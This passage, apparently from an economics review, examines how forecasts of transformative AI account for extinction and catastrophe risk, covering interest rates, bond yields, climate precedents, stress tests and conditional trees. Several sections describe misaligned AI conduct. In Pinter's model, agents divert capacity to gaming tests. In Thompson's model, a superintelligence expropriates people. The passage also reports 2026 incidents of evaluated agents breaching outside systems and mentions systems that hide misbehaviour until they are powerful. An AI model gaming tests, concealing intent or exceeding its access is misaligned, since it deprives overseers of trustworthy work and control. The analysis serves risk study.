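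Growiec and Prettner compare expected welfare across the scenarios. They find that with realistic risk aversion, society should pay a great deal to reduce the chance of extinction. If it can't reduce that chance to zero, it would often do better not to develop transformative AI. This is because well-being has a ceiling, so cornucopia adds only a limited amount to each year of life, while extinction removes every future year. The result reverses only if well-being can rise without limit, and even then they find that people would pay a lot for safety.

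In Jones's single-gamble model, with risk aversion of γ = 2 and growth of 25% a year, building AI is worthwhile only if the chance of catastrophe is below about 6%. Several heads of AI companies have put that chance at 10–25%, so at this degree of risk aversion they should prefer not to build it. Longer lives could change this result.

Growiec and Prettner treat an AI takeover as irreversible and expect a single AI system to end up in charge. Critics would probably dispute this because it rules out people correcting a mistake or playing one system off against another, which makes the results more pessimistic. Growiec and Prettner also leave out accidents and misuse, which makes the results less pessimistic and the total risk too low if those dangers are real.

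People may also spend less on safety than is optimal in the model. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a paradox from Growiec and Prettner's work, in which people who think the world may soon end care less about the distant future and so invest less in projects that would make the world safer.

### Slower adoption or a faster escape from danger

Society can also choose how fast to adopt AI. Acemoglu and Lensman's *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024) studies a technology with large benefits and uncertain harms. As Jones summarises it, delay can be best when the damage is irreversible. Ruan adds a second condition, that adopters don't bear all of the technology's harm.

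Suppose, for example, that AI is worth 10 a year for ten years if it is safe, but there is a 20% chance that it is dangerous and does permanent damage of 300. Adopting it everywhere at once has an expected value of 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 300, or 20. If society instead tries it in a tenth of the economy for a year, then expands if it proves safe and stops if it doesn't, the expected value is 0.8 × 91 − 0.2 × 30, or 66.8.

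The case for going slowly depends on the harm being irreversible. If people could repair the damage at a cost of 10, immediate adoption would be worth 78, more than the trial's 72.6.

A company that bears only a tenth of the permanent damage would also adopt at once, because immediate adoption is worth 74 to the company and the trial is worth 72.2. Acemoglu and Lensman's result therefore bears on regulation. A forecaster who assumes that firms adopt AI at the privately profitable speed is assuming faster growth and more risk than society should want.

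The trial helps only if a small-scale version of the technology reveals the danger. That assumption is reasonable for an AI system that makes bad loans, but doubtful for a system that behaves well until it has enough power to misbehave, or for an attack that happens only once.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024) gives a reason to speed up technology. Humanity may be in a "time of perils", advanced enough to destroy itself but not rich enough to spend much on safety. As people get richer, they value their lives more and pay for more protection. Thompson's *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (2026) summarises the result as showing that accelerating technology does not raise existential risk and may lower it, because safety arrives sooner.

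Suppose the dangerous period lasts 40 years, with a 0.5% chance of extinction each year. The total risk is 18%. If technology advances twice as fast, the period lasts 20 years, and at the same yearly risk the total falls to 9.5%.

| | Length of the dangerous period | Yearly risk | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal speed | 40 years | 0.5% | 18% |
| Double speed, same yearly risk | 20 years | 0.5% | 9.5% |
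| Double speed, twice the yearly risk | 20 years | 1% | 18% |
| Double speed, three times the yearly risk | 20 years | 1.5% | 26% |

The advantage of going twice as fast disappears if it doubles the yearly risk, and if the risk more than doubles, speed makes things worse. The assumption most open to challenge is therefore that protection keeps pace with technology. It may for technology in general, since richer countries have safer roads and factories. But a race between AI companies speeds up AI development in particular, and safety research may not speed up with it.

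This disagreement with Acemoglu and Lensman is partly about where the risk comes from. Moving quickly helps if the danger comes from remaining in a risky state, but if it comes from taking new steps with unknown consequences, it helps to study the consequences first.

### Whether a misaligned system would do harm

The models described so far specify either the chance of catastrophe or how that chance depends on technology and spending. Two recent papers look at what a misaligned AI system would gain from harmful behaviour.

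*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026), a Bank for International Settlements paper dated 25 November, models firms that give computing capacity to AI agents. Each agent splits its capacity between useful work and an unauthorised task, such as passing a test without solving the underlying problem. The agent's objective includes the firm's expected profit and a score from the unauthorised task. The more capacity agents divert in total, the greater the chance of a common loss that destroys part of the economy's output.

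An agent diverts capacity until

m × profit from one more unit of useful work = ψ ÷ (b₀ + b).

Here b is the capacity the agent diverts, ψ and b₀ are constants that set the value of the score, and m is the expected share of profit that survives the common loss. With ψ at 20, b₀ at 1 and a marginal profit of 2, the agent diverts 9 units if no loss is possible. If there is a 20% chance of losing all output, m is 0.8 and the agent diverts 11.5 units. The loss would reduce profit but not the score, so a riskier economy makes useful work less attractive to the agent.

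Pinter describes an opposing price effect, which he calls price discipline. When agents leave less capacity for useful work, firms want fewer workers and wages fall. Lower wages make each remaining unit of useful AI work more profitable, which discourages further diversion.

Because of these opposing forces, the same economy can settle in more than one state. If agents expect little risk, they divert little and the risk stays low, but if they expect a large risk, they divert a lot and bring it about. Profits and human consumption are high in the first state and low in the second. A forecaster who extrapolated from the first state would miss the possibility of the second, even though the economy could move between them without any change in technology.

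In Pinter's one-sector economy, investors may build too much AI capacity because each ignores the risk that its own agents add for everyone. In a two-sector example, more AI in one sector raises prices in the other and draws that sector's agents back to useful work, so a tax on the wrong sector can do harm. Similarly, when all firms spend more on verification, wages rise and useful AI work becomes less profitable, which partly undoes the benefit. Moving money from AI capacity to verification can still raise welfare.

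Pinter asked several leading language models for plausible parameter values and ranges. Their central answers imply a single state with fairly low diversion, in which the common risk adds little. Adverse scenarios imply much larger losses. Pinter presents this as an exploratory exercise and says that measuring AI preferences properly would need careful econometrics. The central answers are weak grounds for reassurance, because a language model's answer about how often AI agents misbehave reflects what people have written about the subject, and the model may itself be misaligned.

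Pinter also assumes that the agent's objective includes its owner's profit, and price discipline depends on this. If the objective did not include profit, the agent would divert everything, whatever happened to wages.

Thompson drops even that assumption. In this model, a superintelligence gives no weight to human welfare and wants resources that people own, such as zinc for making paperclips. It can buy the zinc or steal it. Thompson then removes people's defences from the model one at a time.

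- If people can punish theft by cutting off electricity or computing power, the system does better to trade.
- If it is too strong to punish but has rivals, people can move to a rival that takes less. The system limits its theft to keep them.
- If people can't leave, a patient system still gains by leaving them enough to keep producing. Suppose it could take 100 once and ruin them, or 40 every year. It prefers the yearly 40 as long as it values next year's takings at more than 60% of this year's.
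- If the system has no lasting interest in people, they can threaten to produce only what they need to survive. It can't steal goods that don't exist yet, so it may have to pay in advance.

Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if people can't impose sanctions, they can't leave, and the system is short-sighted. Thompson derives these conditions by ranking payoffs without measuring them, so the model gives no probability that the conditions hold.

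Thompson's case for human survival holds only if people produce something that the system can't get more cheaply without them. Under full automation, the growth formula no longer includes the number of people, and a system that can build its own mines has little reason to preserve human miners. It may also compete with them for land and energy. The case is therefore strongest while AI still depends on human work and weakest in the economies with explosive growth.

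Survival is also a low standard. People who live under a machine that takes 40% of what they make, with no way to leave or object, have permanently lost control of their future, however well the economy performs.

### What a forecaster can use

Jones's value of life gives forecasters a simple way to include deaths. For small gains, when both the gain and the loss are permanent,

acceptable risk of extinction ≈ gain in consumption ÷ value of a year of life.

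If a year of life is worth six years of consumption, the acceptable risk is about a sixth of the gain. The table applies Jones's utility functions to Korinek and colleagues' three scenarios, assuming that everyone's consumption rises in line with GDP. The second column shows the break-even figures for output alone.

| Scenario for 2030 | Output alone | Log utility | γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modest (GDP 1.6% higher) | 1.6% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
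| Substantial (8.3% higher) | 7.7% | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| Extreme (32% higher) | 24% | 4.4% | 3.9% |

Risk aversion (γ) hardly matters for gains of this size, because it makes a large difference only when consumption multiplies. A forecaster working to 2030 can therefore avoid the argument about γ, but still has to address the value of life.

The assumption that everyone gains matters more. In the extreme scenario, where all the gains go to owners of capital, this reasoning implies that people who live on wages should accept no extra risk unless they receive transfers.

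The models are much less help in forecasting other things, such as GDP in a given year or unemployment. Jones's first model realises all the growth and all the risk at once, and the second places the gamble at the moment of adoption, whenever that is, so a budget office could not use either to project GDP in 2035. The models that include failure also don't project unemployment. Pinter, for example, fixes the supply of labour and lets wages adjust until firms hire everyone.

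Most of these models also treat catastrophe as extinction and leave out recoverable disasters. Pinter comes closest to including one. In one version of that model, a common loss reduces saving and AI capacity, and the economy then gradually rebuilds, but the numbers in that version are illustrative.

Jones and Tonetti give dates for their projected growth but don't model any failure of alignment or control. A forecaster could combine their growth path with a yearly chance of catastrophe and an estimate of the damage. That chance would have to come from surveys, and it should probably start rising well before growth does.

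## Reasons for leaving catastrophe out, and what markets show

Forecasters have several reasons for leaving an AI catastrophe out of their figures, and some are good. One is that investors seem unworried. If they expected extinction soon, long-term interest rates should be much higher than they are.

### Planning for futures in which people survive

Many forecasts exist to help someone plan, and nobody can carry out a plan after extinction. A budget office's estimates of taxes and spending matter only in futures where a government still collects taxes. Similarly, suppose a pension fund will owe $100 million in 2050 unless everyone is dead by then, and the chance of that is 10%. Its expected payout is $90 million, but if it saved only that much, it would be $10 million short whenever anyone was alive to be paid. The fund therefore needs to plan with the success-conditional figure of $100 million.

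This is a strong argument for leaving out extinction, but it doesn't cover a recoverable catastrophe, in which governments survive and need their budgets even more. The US federal deficit rose from about $1 trillion in 2019 to $3.1 trillion in 2020, the first year of Covid-19, and an engineered pandemic could be worse. The argument also doesn't help a legislature decide how much to spend on preventing extinction.

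Many official forecasts also cover only a few years. The median expert on the LEAP panel put the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity by 2030 at 1% if progress is rapid. Even if such a catastrophe wiped out all output, a 1% chance of it would lower expected growth by only about 0.2 percentage points a year over five years. The OECD has just raised its forecast of world growth in 2026 by 0.3 points. Adjusting for catastrophe would change the forecast by less than this routine revision, so it is hardly worth doing, though this excuse weakens as forecasts get longer.

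Wynne and Derr set aside both extinction and the benign singularity for lack of evidence, which is more even-handed than including explosive growth and ignoring the danger. But any unprecedented event lacks past cases, so their absence is weak evidence that it won't happen.

Economists may also have a professional reason to avoid the subject. *How Can Economists Have an Impact on the Risks of Transformative AI?*, a guide for researchers, says that economists like to study trade-offs. An existential catastrophe is a "corner solution", an extreme outcome that leaves little to trade off, so papers about it might be hard to publish. The guide offers no evidence that they are, and Jones has published on extinction in leading journals.

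### Probabilities that nobody can check

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to using estimates of p at all. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argue that forecasters have no past cases to count and no well-tested theory of AI like the one astronomers use for asteroids, so they must rely on personal judgement. A good record of forecasting elections or wars doesn't show that someone can tell a 0.1% risk from a 5% one.

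The surveys support them, since informed people who studied the question together still ended up with estimates of 0.12% and 20%. But if readers take the result for a full forecast, leaving p out amounts to setting it to zero. Economists also publish very different estimates of how much AI will add to growth, and those aren't considered too uncertain to publish. The objection is strongest against policies that depend on a particular value of p. Economists don't need a value for p if they state openly that their forecast assumes success.

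A related objection is that adding a guess about extinction ruins a growth forecast. Suppose an institution expects growth of 2.5% next year and then allows for a 1% chance that the economy ends. Its forecast falls to 1.5%. At a 3% chance, the forecast is −0.6%. A finance ministry that relied on either figure would underestimate its tax revenue if the economy survived, and readers couldn't tell whether the institution feared a recession or extinction.

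That is a good reason not to publish the combined number alone. The institution could publish the 2.5% and the 1% separately and let readers combine them when they need to for a decision.

### AI as normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor also give a reason to think that p is low. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, and expect it to change the economy greatly, but over decades, because firms need time to turn new methods into products and reorganise their work around them. Meanwhile, they argue, people can keep control by ordinary means, such as audits, monitoring, limits on what a system can access, and fail-safes. They expect supervising AI to become a large part of human work. They regard catastrophic misalignment as speculative and would rather have governments build resilience than restrict AI because of that risk.

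Self-driving cars fit this pattern fairly well, because regulators and customers could see accidents and punish the companies responsible. Uber suspended its road tests after one of its cars killed a pedestrian in 2018, and later sold its self-driving business. General Motors stopped funding its Cruise robotaxis after a serious accident in 2023, while Waymo, which had expanded more cautiously, kept growing.

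Control is harder when the harm is delayed or falls on outsiders. Catalini and colleagues' model explains why a firm might skip the checks in those cases, even if checking would be better for everyone. The incidents of 2026, in which AI agents under evaluation entered other organisations' systems, are evidence for both sides. The developers' ordinary safeguards failed, but the damage was limited, and at least one company paused some of its training in response.

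The main disagreement is about how fast AI will spread. If it spreads slowly, institutions have time to learn from small accidents, though slow adoption offers less protection against misuse.

The normal-technology view supports a forecast with modest growth and a low p. It can't justify leaving risk out of a forecast in which AI adds 32% to GDP by 2030, because its case for low risk depends on gradual change. A forecaster who expects explosive growth needs another reason to think people will stay in control.

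### Why fast growth and extinction both raise interest rates

Sceptics of transformative AI also argue from investors' behaviour. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) argues that interest rates would be high if investors expected AGI to enrich everyone or to end in disaster.

The reasoning relies on the Ramsey rule, a standard formula for the real interest rate, which is the return on a safe loan after inflation:

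r = ρ + g ÷ σ.

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ is impatience (how much people prefer to consume now), g is the yearly growth of consumption per person, and σ measures how willing people are to move consumption from one year to another. With log utility, σ is 1.

People who expect to be far richer in ten years have little reason to save and good reason to borrow. With fewer savers and more borrowers, interest rates rise. People who expect to be dead in ten years also have little reason to save. A yearly chance of extinction, h, therefore works like extra impatience:

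r = ρ + h + g ÷ σ.

The table sets ρ at 1% and σ at 1.

| What investors expect | Growth (g) | Yearly chance of extinction (h) | Real interest rate (r) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary growth | 1% | 0% | 2% |
| Explosive growth | 30% | 0% | 31% |
| Fast and safe growth | 6% | 0% | 7% |
| Ordinary growth with great danger | 1% | 5% | 7% |
| Fairly fast growth with some danger | 4% | 2% | 7% |

A real interest rate of 7% would suggest that investors expected something extraordinary, but it wouldn't show whether they were hopeful or afraid. A rate near 2% is evidence against the scenarios in all the other rows.

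Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Pricing Transformative AI*, call the two extreme outcomes of AI "doom" and "bliss". A bond's payout is worth nothing in either case, because after doom nobody is left to spend it and after bliss everyone already has all they want. Investors who thought there was a 10% chance that one or the other would happen by 2056 would pay about 10% less for a bond that pays out then.

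Spread over 30 years, that 10% makes little difference to the yearly rate:

rise in the 30-year rate ≈ −ln(1 − p) ÷ 30.

| Chance of doom or bliss within 30 years | Rise in the 30-year real rate |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.17 percentage points |
| 10% | 0.35 points |
| 20% | 0.74 points |
| 50% | 2.3 points |

Interest rates can therefore show that investors don't think an extreme outcome is likely soon, but they are a poor guide to smaller risks. The hazard implied by the LEAP panel's answers for rapid progress would add only about 0.2 percentage points to real rates. A 20% risk of total loss by 2050 would be just enough to cancel the economists' expected gain from rapid progress, yet it would add about 0.9 points.

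### What real interest rates show

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish made the interest-rate argument in a forum post in January 2023. Real rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low, so they concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely for decades or markets were badly underestimating it.

*Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023) tested whether real rates track growth as the theory predicts. Earlier studies had mostly estimated real rates by subtracting a guess about inflation from ordinary bond yields. The paper instead used inflation-linked bonds, whose payments rise with prices. In the US, Britain, Canada and Australia, higher real rates tended to precede faster growth over the next 10 to 20 years. Surveys of professional forecasters on 89 countries gave similar results.

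The four-country comparison is weaker than it looks. The US data run from 1999 to 2022, so the 20-year periods overlap almost completely. None of these countries has had growth anywhere near 30%, the threshold for transformative AI in the paper, so applying the results to transformative AI means extrapolating from ordinary growth. For the effect of extinction risk, Chow and colleagues rely on theory and on earlier research into how the risk of death affects saving.

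In the Mercatus Center podcast *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), Halperin says the 30-year real rate was 2.75% on 31 March 2026. That was the highest in 20 to 25 years but within historical norms. He takes this as evidence that markets don't expect growth of 10% or 30% any time soon, but thinks an expectation of 5% growth would be hard to detect this way. Long-term real rates had risen by about 3.5 percentage points since the depths of the pandemic, probably because of monetary policy.

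Other changes in rates are just as hard to explain. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?*, study r\*, the real interest rate at which the economy is in balance. Many estimates of r\* have risen by about one percentage point since 2020. When they added up the changes in four estimates over three-day windows around major AI releases, they found total declines of 0.23 to 0.35 points. The overall rise therefore doesn't look like the result of investors gradually recognizing AI's importance. News about government deficits explains at most about a fifth of the rise, and they call the rest a puzzle.

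Low rates don't rule out an expected boom either. Uncertainty about future income makes people save more, which lowers rates. New products could also keep people eager to spend however rich they became, so they would have less reason to stop saving. *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (Marginal Revolution, 2026) describes a model by Caleb Maresca in which growth jumps from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero. Households differ in the model, so those who buy safe bonds may be losing out while the economy booms.

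Some of these exceptions apply only to growth. Chow and colleagues point out that the prospect of extinction would raise interest rates even if new products kept people eager to spend. Low rates may therefore be better evidence against expected extinction than against expected growth.

But the risk of a large, recoverable catastrophe lowers interest rates, because people who fear a disaster they might survive want savings to live on afterwards. With log utility, a 1% yearly chance of a catastrophe that halves consumption lowers the real rate by about one point, provided the bonds still pay. A 1% yearly chance of extinction raises it by one point, so the two effects would roughly cancel if investors thought the two equally likely.

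### Bond yields around AI releases

The level of interest rates depends on many things besides AI, so Andrews and Farboodi look at how rates change when news about AI arrives. In the latest version of their paper, *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, they track US government bond yields around 30 dates from November 2022 to December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model.

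Yields fell by an average of more than 0.1 percentage points for some maturities, and the drop lasted about six weeks after the release. To test whether this could be chance, Andrews and Farboodi measured yields around 5,000 sets of random dates. With an adjustment for the many bonds they tested, the fall from three weeks before a release to three weeks after is statistically significant at the 5% level, but the fall over six weeks on either side is not.

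They also used Metaculus forecasts to sort the releases. Forecasters moved their expected date for general AI closer around the time of 17 releases and further away around the time of the other 13. Yields fell mainly around the 17 releases that suggested faster progress.

Under the Ramsey rule, falling interest rates mean that investors expect slower growth or a smaller chance of an extreme outcome. Either would be an odd conclusion to draw from an AI model that was better than expected. In a simple version of the theory with risk aversion of γ = 2, each release would have lowered expected annual growth by about 0.05 percentage points, or the yearly chance of doom or bliss by about 0.1 points. Over 30 releases, the reductions in the chance of doom or bliss add up to 2.9 points.

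That total is hard to believe. The yearly chance could fall by 2.9 percentage points only if investors had put it at 2.9% or more when ChatGPT came out. A chance that high would by itself have added more to real rates than the whole 30-year rate that Halperin quoted in 2026. Andrews and Farboodi also find the sizes surprising and consider other explanations.

- Gains from AI may go mostly to wealthy people, who save much of what they receive and so push rates down.
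- AI may make the US government more likely to repay its debts, by raising growth and tax revenue. Lustig, Kung and Paron (2026), in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, argue for a more optimistic reading of this kind. But the price of insurance against a US default shows no clear pattern around the releases, which counts against it.
- Investors who own no AI shares may expect to lose income, and buy safe bonds as a precaution.

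Yields also seem to react differently to different kinds of model. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) extends the test to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Andrews and Farboodi report that yields rose around those releases. Investors might expect open models to spread the gains more widely or to be more dangerous. Under the Ramsey rule, either belief could raise yields, so the rise doesn't show which one investors hold.

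The study is good evidence that news about AI affects the bond market, but very weak evidence about p, because less fear of extinction, lower expectations of growth, or a change in who gets rich could each explain the fall in yields.

### Why nobody buys a bet on extinction

Markets are good at pricing many risks because people can profit from spotting mistakes in prices. If a trader thinks a company is more likely to go bankrupt than others believe, the trader can buy a contract that pays out if it does. But a contract that paid $100 on human extinction would be worth nothing, however likely extinction was, because no buyer would be alive to collect.

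A trader who expects extinction could instead borrow heavily and spend the money before repayment is due. But few lenders offer unsecured 30-year loans for personal spending, and the debt would ruin the trader if the world survived. Betting that long-term bonds will fall pays off only if other investors become frightened before extinction. Traders therefore have much less incentive to correct a mispriced risk of extinction than a mispriced risk of bankruptcy, so calm markets are less reassuring about extinction.

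Comparing the prices of two bonds doesn't reveal the chance of extinction either. If both pay out in 2050, a chance of extinction before then lowers both prices by the same proportion and leaves their ratio unchanged. Andrews and Farboodi use this to show that a changing chance of doom or bliss can't be the only cause of the fall in yields, because the ratio between ordinary and inflation-linked bond prices changed around AI releases at longer maturities.

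Share prices have a similar weakness. Chen (2026), in *Hedging the Singularity*, models investors who buy AI shares as insurance against losing their livelihoods to AI. In a "singularity", total consumption rises by half, but the typical household's portion of it halves, so the household ends up 25% poorer. AI companies do well in a singularity, so their shares are worth more to people who fear one. The table shows share prices as multiples of yearly dividends.

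| Yearly chance of a singularity | Chance that it causes extinction | AI shares | Other shares | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0% | 10.4 | 9.8 | 1.1 |
| 0.8% | 0% | 21.2 | 12.3 | 1.7 |
| 1.0% | 0% | 26.5 | 13.3 | 2.0 |
| 1.0% | 20% | 20.5 | 12.0 | 1.7 |

Extinction risk makes AI shares less valuable as insurance, because investors who die can't collect the payout. But the second and fourth rows have the same ratio, although one includes no extinction risk and the other a 0.2% chance each year. Someone who saw only share prices couldn't tell which of these two risks investors had assumed.

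Chen's results come from chosen inputs and don't test what investors believe. The comparison with real markets is loose because the technology-heavy NASDAQ index includes many companies outside AI. AI agents wrote most of the paper. Chen warns in the preface that one proposition, about when households would block AI development, is wrong as written, though the prices in the table don't depend on it.

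Companies' investment plans suggest more optimism than bonds do. Wachter and Wachter (2026) report in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* that the five largest US technology firms spent $380 billion on capital projects in 2025 and may spend twice that in 2026. They argue that the firms risk bankruptcy unless profits grow to match. But even a firm that expected extinction would gain nothing by planning for it, so its spending also reflects only the futures in which it survives.

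### The precedent from climate economics

Climate economists have already argued over whether a small chance of catastrophe should dominate a forecast. Martin Weitzman's *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009) showed that it can if the distribution of outcomes has a "fat tail", meaning that the probability of extreme outcomes falls only slowly as they get worse.

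Suppose there is a 1% chance that consumption halves, a 0.5% chance that it falls to a quarter, a 0.25% chance that it falls to an eighth, and so on. With γ = 2, each further halving does roughly twice as much harm to well-being and is half as likely. Each step therefore adds at least as much expected harm as the one before, so the total has no limit. If each step were only a tenth as likely as the last, the whole risk would be equivalent to a certain loss of about 1.4% of consumption. The expected harm depends almost entirely on how quickly the probabilities shrink, which is what scientists know least about.

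William Nordhaus, who built the best-known economic model of climate change, replied in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011). He accepted that tails matter but argued that they dominate only when the tail is very fat, people are very averse to risk, and society cannot learn of the danger and act in time. He also objected that a theory that puts no limit on harm implies that people would give up nearly everything to avoid a tiny chance of ruin, which nobody does.

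Nicholas Stern argued in *The Structure of Economic Modeling of the Potential Impacts of Climate Change* (2013) that the climate science economists relied on already understated the risks, and that their models understated them further. Many models assumed that growth would continue almost regardless of the damage. Some put the cost of 5°C of warming at only 5–10% of GDP, although that much warming could make large regions uninhabitable and cause mass migration and war.

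Stern's criticism applies well to AI forecasts that assume steady growth and leave out the outcomes that would interrupt it. But climate economists had also shown that a model can include a guess about catastrophe. In *Warming the World* (2000), Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer drew on a survey of experts and assumed a 1.2% chance of losing 30% of world income at 2.5°C of warming, and a 6.8% chance at 6°C. Those figures imply expected losses of about 0.4% and 2% of income. AI forecasters could use the LEAP panel's answers in the same way.

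Weitzman's result applies less well to economic forecasts of AI because it concerns well-being, which in his model can fall without limit, whereas GDP can't fall by more than 100%. A 1% chance of extinction therefore lowers expected GDP by about 1%, and a fat tail can't make that loss infinite. In Jones's models, the loss from extinction is also large but finite. For AI, the probability p therefore matters more than the shape of the tail.

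Climate economists also have better data than AI forecasters. They can measure temperatures and estimate how past heat affected harvests and output, although 6°C of warming is far outside the range they have observed. Nobody has a similar measure of how close AI systems are to escaping control. AI also has an unusually large upside, so a forecaster who includes unlikely disasters should include unlikely booms as well.

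Climate change and AI may differ most on Nordhaus's third condition, whether society can learn and act in time. Warming takes decades, so governments have many chances to change course, though they have often wasted them. People will have similar chances to correct mistakes with AI if it develops as slowly as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, but they may have very few if it develops as quickly as the explosive-growth models allow.

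## Scenario forecasts that state the condition

Budget offices, bank supervisors and climate economists have long published figures that hold only under a stated condition, and researchers have tried something similar for AI risk. An AI forecaster could use methods from all of them to report failures of alignment or control without hiding them in a single growth figure. Their experience also suggests how such a forecast could go wrong.

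### The current-law baseline

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) projects the US budget on the assumption that tax and spending laws stay broadly as they are. *An Introduction to the Congressional Budget Office* describes the result as a benchmark for measuring proposed laws and states that it is not a prediction. CBO gives no probability that Congress will leave those laws unchanged, but it does date its assumptions. The economic forecast behind the baseline that CBO (2026) published in February uses trade policy as of 20 November 2025, so readers can tell which later tariffs it leaves out.

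CBO's current-law projections do not follow current law in every respect. According to its *Answers to Questions for the Record* (2026), the agency has to assume that most large programmes continue after they expire, and that Social Security keeps paying full benefits after its main trust fund runs out in 2033. Such departures added $3.1 trillion, before interest, to the deficits that CBO projected for 2026–35.

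When the administration has formally proposed a change but not completed it, CBO usually includes half of the estimated effect, because it doesn't know whether the change will happen or in what form. It includes the whole effect once a rule is final, and none of it if officials have taken no clear public step. In effect, CBO gives each change a probability of 0%, 50% or 100%, and a similar rule for AI would put the probability of a catastrophe at zero until it happened.

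The tariffs of 2025 broke the condition within weeks. CBO had projected $76 billion in customs duties for the fiscal year, but the government collected $195 billion. CBO's review of that year's projections (CBO 2026) found that the deficit was $101 billion smaller than projected in January 2025, but $13 billion larger excluding these duties. CBO had forecast the rest of the budget well, and most of the error came from a policy change that it had not tried to predict. Economists who forecast the effects of AI could make the same comparison after a serious failure of alignment or control, to separate the damage from ordinary errors about adoption or investment.

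When a forecast states its condition, readers who find that condition unrealistic can replace it. For example, Auerbach and Gale (2026) project that US public debt will reach 175% of GDP in 2056 under current law. They also publish a higher "current-policy" projection, which assumes that Congress makes temporary tax cuts permanent.

CBO expects wider use of generative AI to speed up productivity growth. It makes its forecast on the condition that current laws generally stay the same. That condition doesn't cover whether AI stays safe, so the forecast of AI's effect on productivity would need a separate condition about safety.

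### Stress tests and climate scenarios

In a bank stress test, the Federal Reserve invents a severe recession and calculates whether large banks would have enough capital to survive it. In the 2025 scenario, unemployment rose to 10% and house prices fell by a third. The Fed describes such scenarios as hypothetical and normally doesn't assign them probabilities, so a stress test provides F, the outcome after a failure, but not p.

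The first big American test, in early 2009, was an exception. The Fed estimated from past forecasting errors that unemployment in 2010 had roughly a 10% chance of being as high as in its adverse scenario. The test found that ten of the 19 largest banks needed a combined $75 billion of extra capital, and many economists credit its detailed results with restoring confidence. Unemployment averaged 9.3% in 2009, above the adverse scenario's 8.9%.

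Other stress tests missed the danger that mattered. European supervisors passed Ireland's two largest banks in July 2010, and by November the Irish government was negotiating an international rescue, largely because of its banks. In February 2020 the Fed published a scenario in which unemployment peaked at 10%, and two months later Covid-19 pushed actual unemployment above 14%. The Fed's severe scenario for 2022 had short-term interest rates near zero, but Silicon Valley Bank, which was not yet subject to the test, failed in March 2023 after rates rose. An AI stress test built around a cyberattack could mislead in the same way if the actual failure were an engineered pandemic.

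The Network for Greening the Financial System (NGFS), a group of central banks and supervisors, has published climate scenarios since 2020. The scenarios fall into four families, based on how much damage climate change does and how disruptive the move away from fossil fuels is. In an "orderly" transition, governments act early and damage and disruption are both low, while in a "hot house world" they do little and physical damage is severe. The NGFS attaches no probabilities to the scenarios and says they are not forecasts.

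Users of scenario forecasts must still decide how seriously to take each scenario, and any scenario can contain errors. In 2024 the Network for Greening the Financial System (NGFS) adopted a new damage function for its climate scenarios, and its estimates of losses by 2050 rose several-fold. The function came from a study in *Nature* that was retracted in December 2025 after critics found problems, including faulty data for Uzbekistan. Estimates of losses from an AI catastrophe rest on much less data, so forecasters should publish the loss they assume in a form that others can change.

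### Conditional trees for AI risk

The Forecasting Research Institute has a method aimed at AI risk, the conditional tree, which links a distant question to nearer events that would change a forecaster's answer. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) started from the question of whether AI will reduce the human population below 5,000 before 2100. They asked 21 experts and three superforecasters which events would change their estimates, and turned the answers into 75 questions that someone could later settle.

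Some of the events are economic. One question is whether, by 2030, AI systems in some country will have imposed any of several serious restrictions on people. These include freezing assets that affect at least 0.5% of GDP for over a year and preventing at least 5% of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election.

This method does use probabilities. Eight superforecasters estimated how likely each event was, and how high they would put the risk of extinction if it happened and if it didn't. McCaslin and colleagues used these answers to calculate each question's value of information, which is high when an event is reasonably likely and would change the forecaster's estimate of the risk a lot. Among questions that resolve by 2030, theirs were on average nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting sites.

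Even the best question scored only 6.34% of the possible maximum, so knowing its answer would leave most of the uncertainty unresolved. The scores also measure how much eight people expect to change their minds, and it is too early to tell from events whether they should. The public can now forecast four of the indicators in Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024), a series that closes in 2100.

### Building an AI forecast in five steps

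None of these methods projects output or jobs both with and without an AI failure, but a forecaster could combine parts of them.

1. Name the condition, the date and the judge. For example: by the end of 2050, no AI-related event has killed a million people, cut a year's world output by more than 10%, or left governments unable to shut down AI systems. A panel appointed in advance decides whether the condition held.
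2. Cross capability with control. Slow, moderate and rapid progress each split into a success branch and a failure branch, which makes six. A fuller tree would separate recoverable catastrophes from permanent losses.
3. Ask forecasters for the probability of each level of progress, and then for the chance of failure given that level. Multiplying the two gives the probability of each failure branch.
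4. Ask for output and jobs within each branch, with a low, middle and high estimate. Nobody then has to squeeze extinction and ordinary growth into the same three percentiles.
5. Publish the success-conditional figure, p, the outcome in the failure branch, and the overall mean and median side by side.

Most existing AI scenarios leave out the case in which alignment or control fails. Korinek and colleagues vary how much work AI can do and how disruptive it is, so each of their three scenarios would need a second version in which something goes badly wrong. Their model is online as a scenario explorer, which would make the versions in which alignment and control succeed fairly easy to build.

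Scenario forecasts, weighted by the probability of each scenario, should also average to roughly the same figures as unconditional forecasts. Karger and colleagues ran checks of this kind on their survey and invited people to revise forecasts that didn't fit together. The economists' published medians are roughly consistent. Their weighted growth forecasts for 2045–49 average 2.6%, against an unconditional median of 2.5%, and their weighted participation forecasts for 2050 average 57.6%, against 58.3%. Small gaps like these needn't be mistakes, because a weighted average of medians can differ from the overall median.

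### A worked tree

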